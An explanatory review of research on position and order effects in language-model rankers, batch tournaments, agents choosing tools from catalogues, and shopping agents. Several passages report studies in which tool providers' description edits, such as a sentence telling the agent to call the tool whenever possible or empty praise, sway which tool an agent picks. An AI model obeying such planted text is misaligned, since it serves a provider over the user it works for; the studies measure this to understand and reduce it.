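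Du first turned each ranking into a list of exposures. An item at rank r gets a weight of 1/log2(1 + r), the same discount as in nDCG, and items below rank 10 get zero. The weights are scaled to sum to one, which gives 0.220 to the top item and 0.139 to the second. With m orders, the instability of a query is

V = (1/m) × sum over orders of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the list of exposures from one order, x̄ is the average over the m orders, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. V is therefore the variance of each item's exposure, summed over the items. For two orders, V is 0 if they give the same ranking and about 0.0033 if the rankings differ only by a swap of the top two items.

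The trouble starts when a researcher checks the two-order score against a four-order score that includes the same two orders. Call the original pair A and the other pair B. Then

V(all four) = ½V(A) + ½V(B) + ¼‖mean of A − mean of B‖²

The four-order score already includes half of V(A), the quantity meant to predict it. If V(A) and V(B) were unrelated but varied equally, and the last term were constant, V(A) would correlate at 0.71 with the four-order score despite having no power to predict anything new. In real data the terms can be negatively related, so the formula alone doesn't prove that reusing V(A) always inflates the correlation.

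Du therefore measured the inflation by having Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each rank lists of 20 items in eight fixed orders. The lists came from MovieLens, a film dataset with 1,113 queries, and KuaiRec, a short-video dataset with 339. Du kept the score from the first two orders fixed and compared it with targets built from four orders, which included none, one or both of those two. Du chose the orders and comparisons before generating the new rankings.

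| Model and data | Correlation with four fresh orders | Correlation when the target reuses both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MovieLens | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, KuaiRec | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, MovieLens | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, KuaiRec | −0.06 | 0.60 |

When the target reused the two rankings being compared, correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 would make comparing two input orders look like a useful warning sign. With fresh orders, the correlations fell to between −0.06 and 0.28. Du found the same contrast with lists kept exactly as a retriever had returned them. Subtracting the distance between the two reused rankings still left correlations of 0.17 to 0.51, because the target also compared each of them with the other two rankings.

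Running four initial orders instead of two helped in only one case. The correlation with fresh orders rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for Mistral on MovieLens but fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for Qwen on KuaiRec.

These results concern individual queries. A model's average instability over hundreds of queries, such as the 40% for RankZephyr, is much easier to estimate because chance differences between queries largely cancel out. It can show that a ranker is unstable even when a two-order check can't identify the queries that need attention.

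### Movement is not improvement

Accurately predicting that a ranking will change does not show whether it will improve. Du gives an example with two items, whose exposures are 0.55 and 0.45 when the ideal split is 0.65 and 0.35. One change moves the exposures to the ideal split, and another moves them to 0.45 and 0.55. Both changes cover the same distance, about 0.14, but the first removes an error of 0.10 and the second doubles it to 0.20. A measure based only on distance gives both changes the same value.

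The experiments agree with the algebra. Instability over the first two orders had correlations of 0.14 to 0.43 with how far a ranking moved when Du combined the four fresh orders. Its correlations with the benefit of that move, meaning a better balance of exposure between popular and less popular items, were close to zero (−0.13 to 0.03). On average, combining the orders improved this balance on MovieLens and worsened it on KuaiRec. These figures don't show how combining orders affects relevance.

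The study covers two models with 7 billion parameters, lists of 20 recommendations and one fixed set of eight orders. Larger models or passage rankers might behave more predictably. But the check needs fresh orders whatever the model's size, because that requirement follows from the arithmetic.

### Which comparisons need a shuffled run

Someone choosing a ranker for a search engine with a fixed retriever can rely on the ordinary scores, because the ranker will also receive sorted lists in use. A shuffled run is necessary when a paper concludes that one model judges relevance better than another.

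Shuffling the input matters most when comparing a listwise ranker with a pointwise one, because only the listwise model can use the retriever's order. On the eight BEIR collections, Ke and colleagues report 54.4 points for ResRank and 51.4 for monoT5, an older pointwise ranker. With shuffled input, ResRank scores 51.6, and its lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.3. The shuffled score may somewhat understate how well ResRank judges relevance if it learned to rank from sorted lists, but the 3-point lead is poor evidence that it judges relevance better than monoT5.

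Two listwise rankers need to be tested on shuffled inputs when the gap between them is no larger than a typical order effect. ResRank leads GPT-4 by 0.7 points and ListT5-3B, a smaller listwise model, by 1.4, but shuffling alone lowered ResRank's score by 2.8. The other two may depend on input order more or less than ResRank does, so the sorted results don't show which of the three judges relevance best. Models that give many tied grades need the same check, or at least a tie rule that ignores input order, because GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from its ties.

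If one ranker leads another by enough, a single shuffled run can rule out input order as the cause. PE-Rank, which also compresses each passage into a single vector, scored 48.4 with sorted input. ResRank scored 3.2 points higher than that with shuffled input, so its lead doesn't depend on BM25's ordering, unless shuffling would have raised PE-Rank's score as it raised ResRank's on TREC-COVID.

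## Showing a whole list or splitting it into batches

A developer with 900 candidates can put them all in one prompt or show the model a few at a time. Splitting them into batches of 20 keeps every candidate near the top of its list, but it also shortens the prompt and gives the model fewer candidates to compare at once. Either of those last two changes could improve the results by itself, so better results from batches don't show that position was the problem.

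### Three procedures

The simplest procedure shows the whole list in one prompt and asks for a winner or a full ranking.

A sliding window starts at the bottom of the list. With 100 passages and a window of 20, the model first ranks slots 81 to 100. The program writes the new order back into the list and moves the window up by ten, so the best ten passages from the first call are ranked again with the passages in slots 71 to 80. The window reaches the top on the ninth call, and the calls have to run one after another.

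A tournament splits the list into separate batches and sends the best of each to the next round. The batches in a round can run at the same time, but a candidate that is unfairly eliminated cannot return. Keeping only the winners also wastes information. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) illustrates this with the old puzzle of finding the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at once. Seven races are enough, but only if one uses the full finishing order of each race.

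A model that ranked candidates by fixed scores would pick the same winner under all three procedures. When the winners differ, the model's judgement must depend on something besides the candidates themselves.

### Full rankings and sliding windows

*Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ranking the whole list at once with ranking it in sliding windows, soon after models became able to read 100 passages at once. Without special training, models did better with sliding windows. Averaged over eight BEIR collections, GPT-4o scored 53.1 points on nDCG@10 with sliding windows and 50.8 with the whole list, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 and 40.7.

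Fine-tuning reversed the result. Mistral 7B originally scored 45.2 with windows and 40.1 with the whole list. After training on rankings by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 50.5 with windows and 52.6 with the whole list. However, the whole-list version learned from complete rankings of 100 passages, and the window version from rankings of 20. A whole-list version trained on GPT-4o's rankings also depended heavily on sorted input. On one collection, its score fell from 72.6 to 20.3 when the passages were shuffled, while plain BM25 scored 50.6. The test is worth repeating because the model went from well above BM25 to well below it.

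*JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) shuffled 1,000 passages before GPT-4.1-mini ranked them. The model scored 57.7 with the whole list, 73.5 with sliding windows of 100, and 70.9 with overlapping batches of 100 run in parallel. Because the passages were shuffled, the retriever's order can't explain these gaps. But the windows showed most passages twice and the batches showed each passage three times, so the model also had more chances to pick out a good one.

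Lists don't have to be that long for batches to help. When Hang Li and colleagues used three small models to pick the ten best of 100 passages, quality was the same with 3 or 20 passages per call but dropped at 50 and 100. Batching can also change which ranking method looks best. In *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), scoring passages by the model's internal attention beat having it write out a ranking, by 45.7 to 42.8, when all 100 passages shared a prompt, but the order of the methods changed with sliding windows of 20.

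### Searching for the best material

In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) compared whole lists with tournaments in a search task. The model sees the materials tested so far, with their measured values, and a randomly ordered list of the untested ones. It picks one, learns its value, and continues until it picks the best material in the pool, ideally in as few picks as possible. Five open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, each searched from the same 25 starting points.

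Two of the four tasks used the same 921 alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. One was to find the highest Kerr rotation, which is how far a magnetic surface turns the polarisation of reflected light, and the other was to find the highest coercivity, or resistance to demagnetisation. The third task was to find the strongest of 312 steels, and the fourth was to find which of 81 ceramics deforms most in an electric field.

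In the tournaments, the model chose one winner from each random batch of 20. With 920 alloys left, a single pick takes 50 calls: 46 in the first round, three in the second and one in the final. The table shows the average number of picks with the whole list and then with batches.

| Chooser | Kerr rotation | Coercivity | Steels | Ceramics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 → 13 | 210 → 390 | 44 → 78 | 14 → 15 |
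| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 → 14 | 195 → 469 | 48 → 65 | 19 → 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46 → 22 | 290 → 380 | 50 → 53 | 28 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 111 → 17 | 236 → 242 | 88 → 33 | 14 → 12 |
| Standard statistical method | 8 | 92 | 43 | 18 |
| Random picks | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |

The table leaves out the fifth model, Qwen3.5-397B, because it was too expensive to run on the full lists for three tasks. Demir and colleagues used large batches in place of the full lists for those tasks.

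DeepSeek gained most from batches on Kerr rotation, but it only rose from fifth place to fourth because the other models also got faster. The ranking changed much more on steels, where DeepSeek went from last with whole lists to first with batches, and Gemma went from first to fourth.

### Measuring slot bias with KL divergence

Since the lists were in random order, the most promising material was equally likely to be in any slot. A model that judged only content would therefore spread its picks evenly. Demir and colleagues measure the departure from an even spread with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide the list into equal sections and calculate

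D = sum over sections of q × ln(q/u)

Here q is the share of picks that fall in a section and u is the share expected from an even spread. Suppose there are four sections, so u is 0.25, and a model makes 70% of its picks in the first section and 10% in each of the others. Then D = 0.7 × ln(2.8) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.4) = 0.45. D is 0 if the picks are spread evenly and ln 4, or 1.39, if they all fall in the first section.

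When the models saw the whole list of steels, D ranged from 0.75 for Qwen3.5-35B to 1.47 for DeepSeek. A model would score 0.75 if it picked evenly from only 47% of the list, and 1.47 if it picked evenly from only 23%. DeepSeek almost never chose a steel beyond slot 100. With about 300 steels in a new random order each time, the best one would be among the first 100 for roughly one pick in three. That could slow a search about threefold, which is close to the ratio between DeepSeek's 88 picks with the whole list and 33 with batches.

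Demir and colleagues warn against comparing the values for batches directly with those for the whole list. They used 150 sections for both, but a batch has only 20 slots, so 130 sections are always empty and even a perfectly unbiased model would score ln(150/20) = 2.01. On steels, the batch values run from 2.04 to 2.13, which is higher than with the whole list. Subtracting 2.01 leaves 0.03 to 0.12, the same as picking evenly from about 97% to 89% of the slots. The models still had some slot bias within batches, but much less than with the whole list.

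### Less slot bias, slower search

The coercivity results show that this reduction doesn't explain the faster searches. Gemma's D on that task was 1.60 with the whole list and about 0.07 with batches, after the same subtraction, but its search slowed from 210 picks to 390. The Kerr rotation task used the same alloys, list length and batch size, and there batches more than halved Gemma's picks. If shorter lists simply let the model read every candidate properly, batches should have helped on both tasks.

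A likely reason is that the model's ideas about coercivity were wrong. A tournament lets a model apply its judgement more consistently across the whole pool, which helps only if that judgement is good. With a randomly ordered whole list, slot bias makes some picks close to random, and random picks can find good candidates that a model with poor judgement would pass over. Qwen3.5-27B needed 469 picks with batches, slightly more than random picking would need. Demir and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the possibility alone makes search speed a poor measure of slot bias.

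### Separating slot, length and rivals

Another condition could show why batches help or hurt. Every prompt would contain all 920 alloys, with a block of 20 marked as the only ones the model may choose. These blocks would replace the batches in the tournament. The prompt would then be as long as the one showing the whole list, but each alloy would be compared only with the alloys in its block, as in a batch. Moving the marked block up and down the list would change only its position.

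If the model chose as well as it does with short batches, regardless of where the marked block appeared, the difference from the whole list would come from the number of options. If it chose that well only when the block was near the top, position would matter. If it chose differently from short batches wherever the block appeared, the likely cause would be either the length of the prompt or distraction from the 900 unmarked alloys. Replacing those alloys with unrelated text would help to tell these two causes apart.

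In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran several simpler controls on questions with one right answer among 5 to 640 candidates. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 95.3% with 5 candidates to 62.2% with 160. In a separate test, adding up to 7,520 tokens of filler without adding candidates never lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA. On MIMIC, where the model chooses a diagnosis for a hospital patient, filler lowered its accuracy by up to 8.5 points. Length therefore seems to explain little of the fall on HotpotQA, but this control is weak. The filler was only about half as long as a list of 160 passages, and it repeated a note that it was irrelevant, which made it much easier to ignore than 155 more plausible answers.

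The right answer was harder to find when Lin and colleagues moved it later in the list and kept the distractors fixed, especially in long lists. Given a list of 160 diagnoses, Llama chose from the first fifth 81% of the time and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the right answers were spread evenly. Numbering the candidates backwards left the pattern in place, so the models weren't just choosing low numbers.

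They also showed the whole list in several random orders and then held a final among the winners. This varies each candidate's position while keeping the full length and all the rivals in the first round. With 160 candidates, Llama's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 76.5%, using about six calls per question. A tournament reached 71.0% with 42 calls. On these figures, reshuffling gained at least as much as splitting the list, which would suggest that position, or the benefit of several votes, matters more than length or rivals. But the same paper reports an average of only 54.4% for reshuffling over five random seeds, in what seems to be the same setting, and doesn't explain the difference. Until that difference is explained, the comparison can't show which factors matter more.

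Adding distractors can lower accuracy even without any slot effect. On MIMIC, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. In the logit choice model with equally tempting distractors and no slot effects, 98.5% with 5 candidates means that the right answer is about 263 times as likely to be chosen as any single distractor. With 639 distractors, its chance of being chosen is then 263/(263 + 639), or 29%, which is lower than GPT-5.4's actual accuracy. This prediction is rough because the 98.5% rests on only three errors in 200 questions, but one should still expect a large fall in accuracy with a longer list, even without slot effects.

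### Which candidates share a batch

Which passages share a batch can affect the ranking even when batch size stays the same. In *Deal With It*, Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rank 100 BM25 results in five batches of 20, then rank the top four from each batch in a final round. One version kept the retriever's order, so the first batch held ranks 1 to 20, the second held ranks 21 to 40, and so on. The other dealt the passages across the batches in turn, so the first batch held ranks 1, 6, 11 and so on. Averaged over ten collections, consecutive batches scored 54.9 and dealt batches scored 57.6, a difference of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.6 to 4.0). Both versions used six calls with 20 passages each, so neither the length of the list nor the number of slots can explain the gap.

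The loss comes from keeping only four passages per batch. If seven of the ten best passages are in the first batch, three of them are dropped even if the model ranks that batch perfectly. A better retriever makes this worse because it puts more of the best passages in the first batch. Random batches scored 57.4, about the same as dealing. Demir and colleagues used random batches and needed only one winner, so this problem doesn't explain their slower searches.

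With sensible batches, the choice between sliding windows and tournaments seems to affect speed more than quality. Clavié and colleagues found that scores for sliding windows and their own two-round tournament differed by 0.09 points on average across six models. With 1,000 candidates, one of the models took 115 seconds per query with windows and 10 seconds with a three-round tournament, and the scores were again nearly equal. The researchers didn't test the whole list in one prompt, so these results don't show how much batching helps.

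### Repeated random batches

In a single tournament, a good candidate can still lose because it was in a bad position or the model misjudged one batch. *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (Gross, 2025) describes SiftRank, a program that ranks every candidate several times before dropping any. It shuffles the whole pool, splits it into batches of about ten, and records each candidate's rank within its batch. It repeats these steps with new shuffles and averages each candidate's ranks. When the sorted averages show a stable bend between a small strong group and the rest, SiftRank keeps the strong group and repeats the process with it. A cap, such as 50 shuffles per round, limits the computation.

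Gross used SiftRank to find the code that fixed a login flaw in a firewall update with 2,197 changed functions. SiftRank ranked 2,713 functions and pairs of linked functions in batches of five against the public description of the flaw. This took 7,622 model calls and 99 seconds, and cost 82 cents. A further step grouped related functions, and the group containing the vulnerable function ranked first of 119.

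That is one success, with no whole-list run or single tournament for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the repetition helped or whether slots were ever a problem. The effect of slots would be easy to measure in SiftRank, because every shuffle gives each candidate a random slot and random rivals in a batch of fixed size. If the program also logged the slots, a regression of rank on slot would show how much position mattered, with the number of rivals held constant.

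## Choosing a tool from a catalogue

An agent acts by using tools, programs that do things like fetch a weather forecast or send an email. The developer's software puts a catalogue in the prompt that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it takes. The model answers a request by writing a call that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. Many catalogues follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets one agent use tools from unrelated providers.

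The model has no access to a tool's code, and it has information about the tool's reliability only if the catalogue entry or the training text mentions it. Providers usually write their own descriptions, so a choice between two weather services may depend on a few sentences of advertising and on which service is listed first.

Researchers have tested the effect of order with two designs. The first makes one tool correct and moves it through the catalogue, as placement experiments do with the gold document, to show where an agent fails to find or use it. The second offers several tools that could all do the job, to show how the agent chooses among them.

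### One correct tool among hundreds

In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) built catalogues of 8,000 to 120,000 tokens, or about 49 to 741 tools, by adding randomly drawn tools around the correct one. They put the correct tool at five depths, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The table gives the best and worst accuracy on one of their three sets of requests. In the first pair of columns, the catalogue's length varies and the correct tool stays at 10% depth. In the second pair, the depth varies and the catalogue stays at its longest. To save money, they tested GPT-4o at only three lengths and three depths.

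| Model | Best length (%) | Worst length (%) | Best depth (%) | Worst depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81 | 9 | 18 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 22 | 32 | 19 |
| BitAgent-8B | 92 | 12 | 57 | 12 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92 | 28 | 71 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 45 | 45 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 83 | 83 | 74 |

For Granite and Llama, the length of the catalogue reduced accuracy far more than the position of the correct tool did. Kate and colleagues describe Granite as lost in the middle, with better results when the correct tool was near the beginning or the end. But in the longest catalogue, Granite made the right call at most 18% of the time, even at its best positions.

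ToolACE's results show how easily the effects of catalogue length and tool position can be confused. With the correct tool near the start, its accuracy fell by 64 points as the catalogue grew. But in the longest catalogue, moving the tool to a different slot raised accuracy from 28% to 71%, so about two thirds of that loss depended on position. ToolACE, BitAgent and Llama tended to do better with the tool in a later slot, while QwQ did best with it near the start. An experimenter who tested only the slot near the start would have wrongly attributed most of ToolACE's loss to length and missed QwQ's worst results.

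Even GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, had a gap between depths of 9 points on this set of requests, 6 on another and 16 on the third.

Some of these failures have little to do with finding the tool. A call counts as correct only if its inputs are right too, and badly formatted calls were among the most common errors. With the longest catalogues, Mistral Large became verbose and invented function names. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones had much smaller slot gaps in Yining Li and colleagues' tests with 20 passages. That is weak evidence that the gaps would also be smaller in a catalogue of 741 tools.

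A test that varies only the number of tools can't show a position effect. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 requests, each with one correct tool among 10, 50 or 100. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 92.4% to 88.2%, and the other two models lost 9 to 10 points between the shortest and longest lists. The study neither varied nor reported the correct tool's position. On randomly ordered lists of 100, a model would score 88% whether it missed every tool in the last 12 positions and no others, or missed 12% of tools in every position.

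The added tools could explain the whole decline in accuracy. If all distractors are equally likely to be chosen and position has no effect, the logit choice model predicts that 98.2% accuracy among 10 tools will fall to 83% among 100, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell less than that.

The usual remedy is to have a retriever shorten the catalogue first. With 2,000 tools in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 65% of the time. When a retriever narrowed the list to ten, the model chose correctly 76% of the time, even though the correct tool was missing from the ten about one time in eight. As with batches, a shorter list changes several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the correct tool's position.

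Shuffling a short list is a cruder check because it can't show which positions helped. In *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) shuffled sets of about five tools for tasks that often needed more than one. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 54% to 51%, a difference that was not significant. DeepSeek-V2's fell from 41% to 27% on one set of 200 tasks and from 40% to 32.5% on another. A shuffle should lower average success only if the original order favoured the needed tools, so that order probably raised DeepSeek's original score.

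### Several tools that would all do

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical copies of a tool and found that the models favoured the copy listed first. Their paper, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (first circulated as *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*), mainly studies how editing a tool's description affects models' choices. Position can confound those results, because an edit to the first tool could appear to work even if it had no effect.

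In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services or translators, from a commercial marketplace. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could satisfy. Each model they tested answered every request five times, once for each rotation of the tool list.

They measure bias as the distance between a model's picks and an even split. For K tools, where tool i gets a share P(i) of the picks, the tool bias is

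δ = ½ × sum over tools of |P(i) − 1/K|

This is the total variation distance, the share of picks that would have to move to make the split even. If one of five tools gets 60% of the picks and the others get 10% each, δ = ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. With five tools, δ ranges from 0 to 0.8. The slot bias uses the same formula with slots in place of tools.

| Model | Tool bias after rotation | Slot bias |
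|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Chance explains little of this. An unbiased model making 500 independent picks would still score about 0.04, because random picks rarely split exactly evenly. All seven models therefore favoured some tools over others, even though each tool appeared in each slot equally often. Most also had a slot bias of similar size.

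Blankenstein and colleagues average slot bias and tool bias into one overall score, which doesn't show whether a model favours certain slots or certain tools. A model that always picks slot 1 has a slot bias of 0.8 and, after rotation, a tool bias of 0. A model that always picks the same tool has a slot bias of 0 and a tool bias of 0.8, so both would get an overall score of 0.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 mini both score 0.377 overall, but slot bias accounts for more of DeepSeek-V3.2's score.

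They also observed that groups with a strong tool bias usually had a weak slot bias, and vice versa. They conclude that models rely on position when no tool clearly dominates. That is plausible, but rotation would produce some of this pattern anyway. A tool that wins in all five rotations wins once from each slot, so its wins show no slot bias.

Rotation also keeps neighbouring tools together, which can create a false preference for the first of two good tools. Blankenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with random orders for GPT-3.5, and no tool's share moved by more than about ten percentage points. This suggests that rotation doesn't explain the large preferences, though it could still explain small ones. The check covered only GPT-3.5, the oldest of the seven models.

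### Breaking ties or skipping text

A model that favors certain slots among equivalent tools may be breaking ties by position or making poor use of the later entries. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), a study of whether sales language influences agents, provides the best evidence for separating the two explanations.

In the main experiments, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each received a request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool. Every pair ran in both orders. Wang's order gap is the share of picks a tool gets when it is listed first minus its share when it is listed second. With identical listings, the gap was 72 points for both models, so they picked the first tool about 86% of the time.

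The preferred position varies by model. In an earlier exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, GPT-5.4-mini picked the first in 97% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 80%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79%. A provider at the top of a registry would therefore gain customers from some agents and lose them from others.

The content of the listings greatly changed the gap. The table gives the gap in points, where positive numbers indicate a preference for the first slot and negative numbers a preference for the second.

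| Difference between the two tools | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical listings) | +72 | +72 |
| None that matters (equivalent listings) | +47 | +78 |
| One covers the wrong region or language | 0 | 0 |
| One asks for personal data it doesn't need | 0 | 0 |
| One has too low a numeric limit, but its description praises it | −71 | −14 |

When a request concerned the weather in Nairobi and one service covered only the United States, both models chose the worldwide service every time, whether it was listed first or second. This fits with the models using position to break ties between equally suitable tools. If they had ignored the second listing, they should sometimes have missed the worldwide service when it was listed second.

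The effect of praise is more direct evidence that the models used the second listing. Wang added four kinds of empty praise to one of two otherwise equivalent tools, such as a claim that developers love it. When that tool was listed second, the praise raised its share from 29% to 98% for nano and from 8% to 82% for mini, which could not have happened if the models had skipped the second listing.

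Blankenstein and colleagues got a compatible result when they tested a remedy. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to list every tool out of eight that could handle a request, and it named 89% of the suitable tools and almost no unsuitable ones. A small model can evidently recognise several suitable tools, so a model that favours one of them hasn't necessarily overlooked the others. Picking at random from Qwen's list cut the slot bias from 0.42 to 0.08 and the tool bias from 0.34 to 0.11, but it would also ignore any good reason to prefer one of the suitable tools.

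Still, a fixed bonus for the first slot doesn't explain all of Wang's results. In one task, the agent had to send a newsletter to 120 people. The praised tool allowed 3 recipients per message and the plain one allowed 500. Over four tasks of this kind, nano chose the plain, more capable tool about 85% of the time when it came second and about 14% when it came first. Perhaps the praise and the low limit roughly cancelled out for nano, so position decided the choice. But nano favoured the second slot in these tasks, whereas it favoured the first when the listings were identical.

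The slot effect also varied by application area. Wang kept three areas sealed until the analysis was fixed. In those areas, nano's gap for equivalent listings was 5 points, with an interval from −12 to 22, compared with 47 points in the original eleven. The gap for identical listings remained large, at 65 points. The equivalent tools in the sealed areas may have given nano more differences on which to base a choice, but it is hard to tell with only three areas.

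Making the listings easier to compare reduced the effect of order. Wang rewrote them as labelled fields, with one line each for the function, the limit and the provider's sales text. On the numeric tasks, nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials with prose listings, 75% with labelled fields and 88% once Wang also removed the sales text. The order gap shrank from 71 points to 48 and then to 20. Nano had already chosen correctly in 84% of trials with prose listings that had no sales text, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the influence of that text. The new format alone had no effect on mini, but removing the sales text raised its score from 87% to 100% and eliminated its order gap.

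These numeric results come from only four applications and varied a good deal. With labelled fields and no sales text, nano was right in 95% of email trials but only 70% of trials with a 300-megabyte file, where the limits were 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. Wang also decided to break the results down by type of limit only after seeing the data. The breakdown is a good reason to test labelled fields in a real registry, but a weaker reason to expect the same gains there.

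### Why two listings are not enough

An agent choosing between two tools can find the right one by elimination, without reading its description. If the first service covers only the United States and the request is about Nairobi, the second must be the answer. The zero gap for coverage limits is therefore slightly weaker evidence of careful reading than it looks. Elimination helps much less in a catalogue of 741 tools, because ruling out the first still leaves 740.

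Granite's dip appeared in catalogues of tens of thousands of tokens, and ToolACE became more sensitive to the slot as the catalogue grew. A prompt with two short descriptions can't reproduce either effect, and it also has no middle slots. An agent could break ties between two tools and still fail to use the text in slot 300 of a long catalogue.

Wang ran a small test with five tools, one of which had a promotional description. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked that tool in every trial, regardless of its position, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. So at least three of the four models used the text in all five positions, but this may not hold for catalogues of hundreds of tools.

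A better experiment would combine the two designs by placing five equivalent tools among several hundred irrelevant ones, then varying both the group's position in the catalogue and the order within the group. A second version would make one of the five clearly better, to test whether position affects the choice only when the tools are equivalent or whether the agent also fails to use the text in certain parts of the catalogue.

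The short-list results may matter more for many agents, because a retriever often narrows a large catalogue to a handful of tools before the model chooses. The model's list is then much like those of Blankenstein and colleagues. But a retriever normally puts the closest match first, which again confounds position with relevance.

### Preferred descriptions and preferred providers

Descriptions still affect which tool a model chooses when the order is balanced. Faghih and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original descriptions. Wang repeated one of the edits, a sentence telling the agent to call the tool whenever possible, and ran every pair in both orders. The sentence raised the tool's share by 49 points for nano and 38 for mini, out of a possible gain of about 50.

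The effect of a weaker claim can reverse with the order of the tools. Praise that cited expert approval lowered nano's picks of the praised tool from 76% to 63% when that tool came first, but raised them from 29% to 56% when it came second. Someone who tested only one order would conclude either that endorsements backfire or that every provider should use them. Averaged over both positions, the gain is 7 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero, but this average doesn't describe the effect in either position very well.

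For mini, a claim of popularity raised a second-listed tool's share from 8% to 42% but left a first-listed tool's share almost unchanged (86% without the claim, 84% with it). The first-listed tool's share had little room to rise. A provider whose tool is lower in the list may gain much more from such a claim than one whose tool is already first. Data from a registry that always lists the same tool first would therefore be misleading about which descriptions work.

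A strong slot habit can also hide a preference, even in balanced trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy description in 68% of balanced trials, the lowest figure of five models, so it looks fairly resistant to advertising. But it chose the second slot in 74% of those trials. In the two areas where it chose each slot about equally often, it picked the sales-heavy tool 89% of the time. Wang selected those two areas afterwards, so 89% is no better as a general estimate than 68%. Still, the comparison suggests that some of Claude's apparent resistance came from its habit of choosing the second slot.

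Testing for a preference between providers requires one more control, because each provider comes with its own description. After rotation, most of the larger models in Blankenstein and colleagues' study favoured the same tools, which rules out a simple slot effect as the explanation but doesn't show that they favoured the same companies. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group changed Gemini's distribution of picks by 0.34 on average, on the same scale as δ. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but had little effect in another. Scrambling the names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Much of the apparent preference for certain providers may therefore be a preference for the wording of their descriptions.

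Familiarity can also affect which tool a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-identification tool. With the same prompts as before, that tool's share of picks rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. An even split would have given it 20%, so exposure in training can increase a model's preference for a provider without making it the favourite.

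In Wang's exploratory test of real brands with balanced positions, GPT-5.4-mini chose Brave Search's own description over a listing for DuckDuckGo in 97.5% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose each exactly half the time, which could reflect either indifference or its tendency to choose the second slot. Comparing each trial with its reversed version would help distinguish between these explanations.

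## Choosing products, hotels and job candidates in randomised positions

When someone asks an agent to buy a good mousepad, there is no single right answer. An experiment on such a choice can't measure accuracy, so it estimates preferences, such as how much a lower price or a familiar brand raises the chance that the agent picks a product.

### Eight products on a page

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to measure these preferences. It shows an agent a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, all from one category, such as toothpaste or office lamps. The agent has to buy one for a typical customer. In each of 500 scenarios per category, a program shuffles the products and draws new prices, ratings and review counts around the real ones. It also puts a "Sponsored" tag on one to four random products and the platform's own "Overall Pick" recommendation tag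 on another. Because the program assigns positions, prices and tags at random, a logit choice model can separate their effects.

The table shows the fitted slot coefficients. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, so their coefficients are zero.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | +1.22 | +1.05 | +0.34 |
| First column | −0.30 | +1.12 | −0.26 |
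| Second column | +0.56 | +0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column | +0.42 | −0.01 | +0.16 |

These coefficients give the probability of picking each slot when all eight products are identical. Each slot's weight is the exponential of the sum of its row and column coefficients. For Claude, the bottom right slot has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and the second slot in the top row has a weight of exp(1.22 + 0.56) = 5.9. The eight weights add up to 22, so the bottom right slot gets 4.5% of the picks and the second slot in the top row gets 27%. The top left slot gets 11%, slightly less than an even share of 12.5%.

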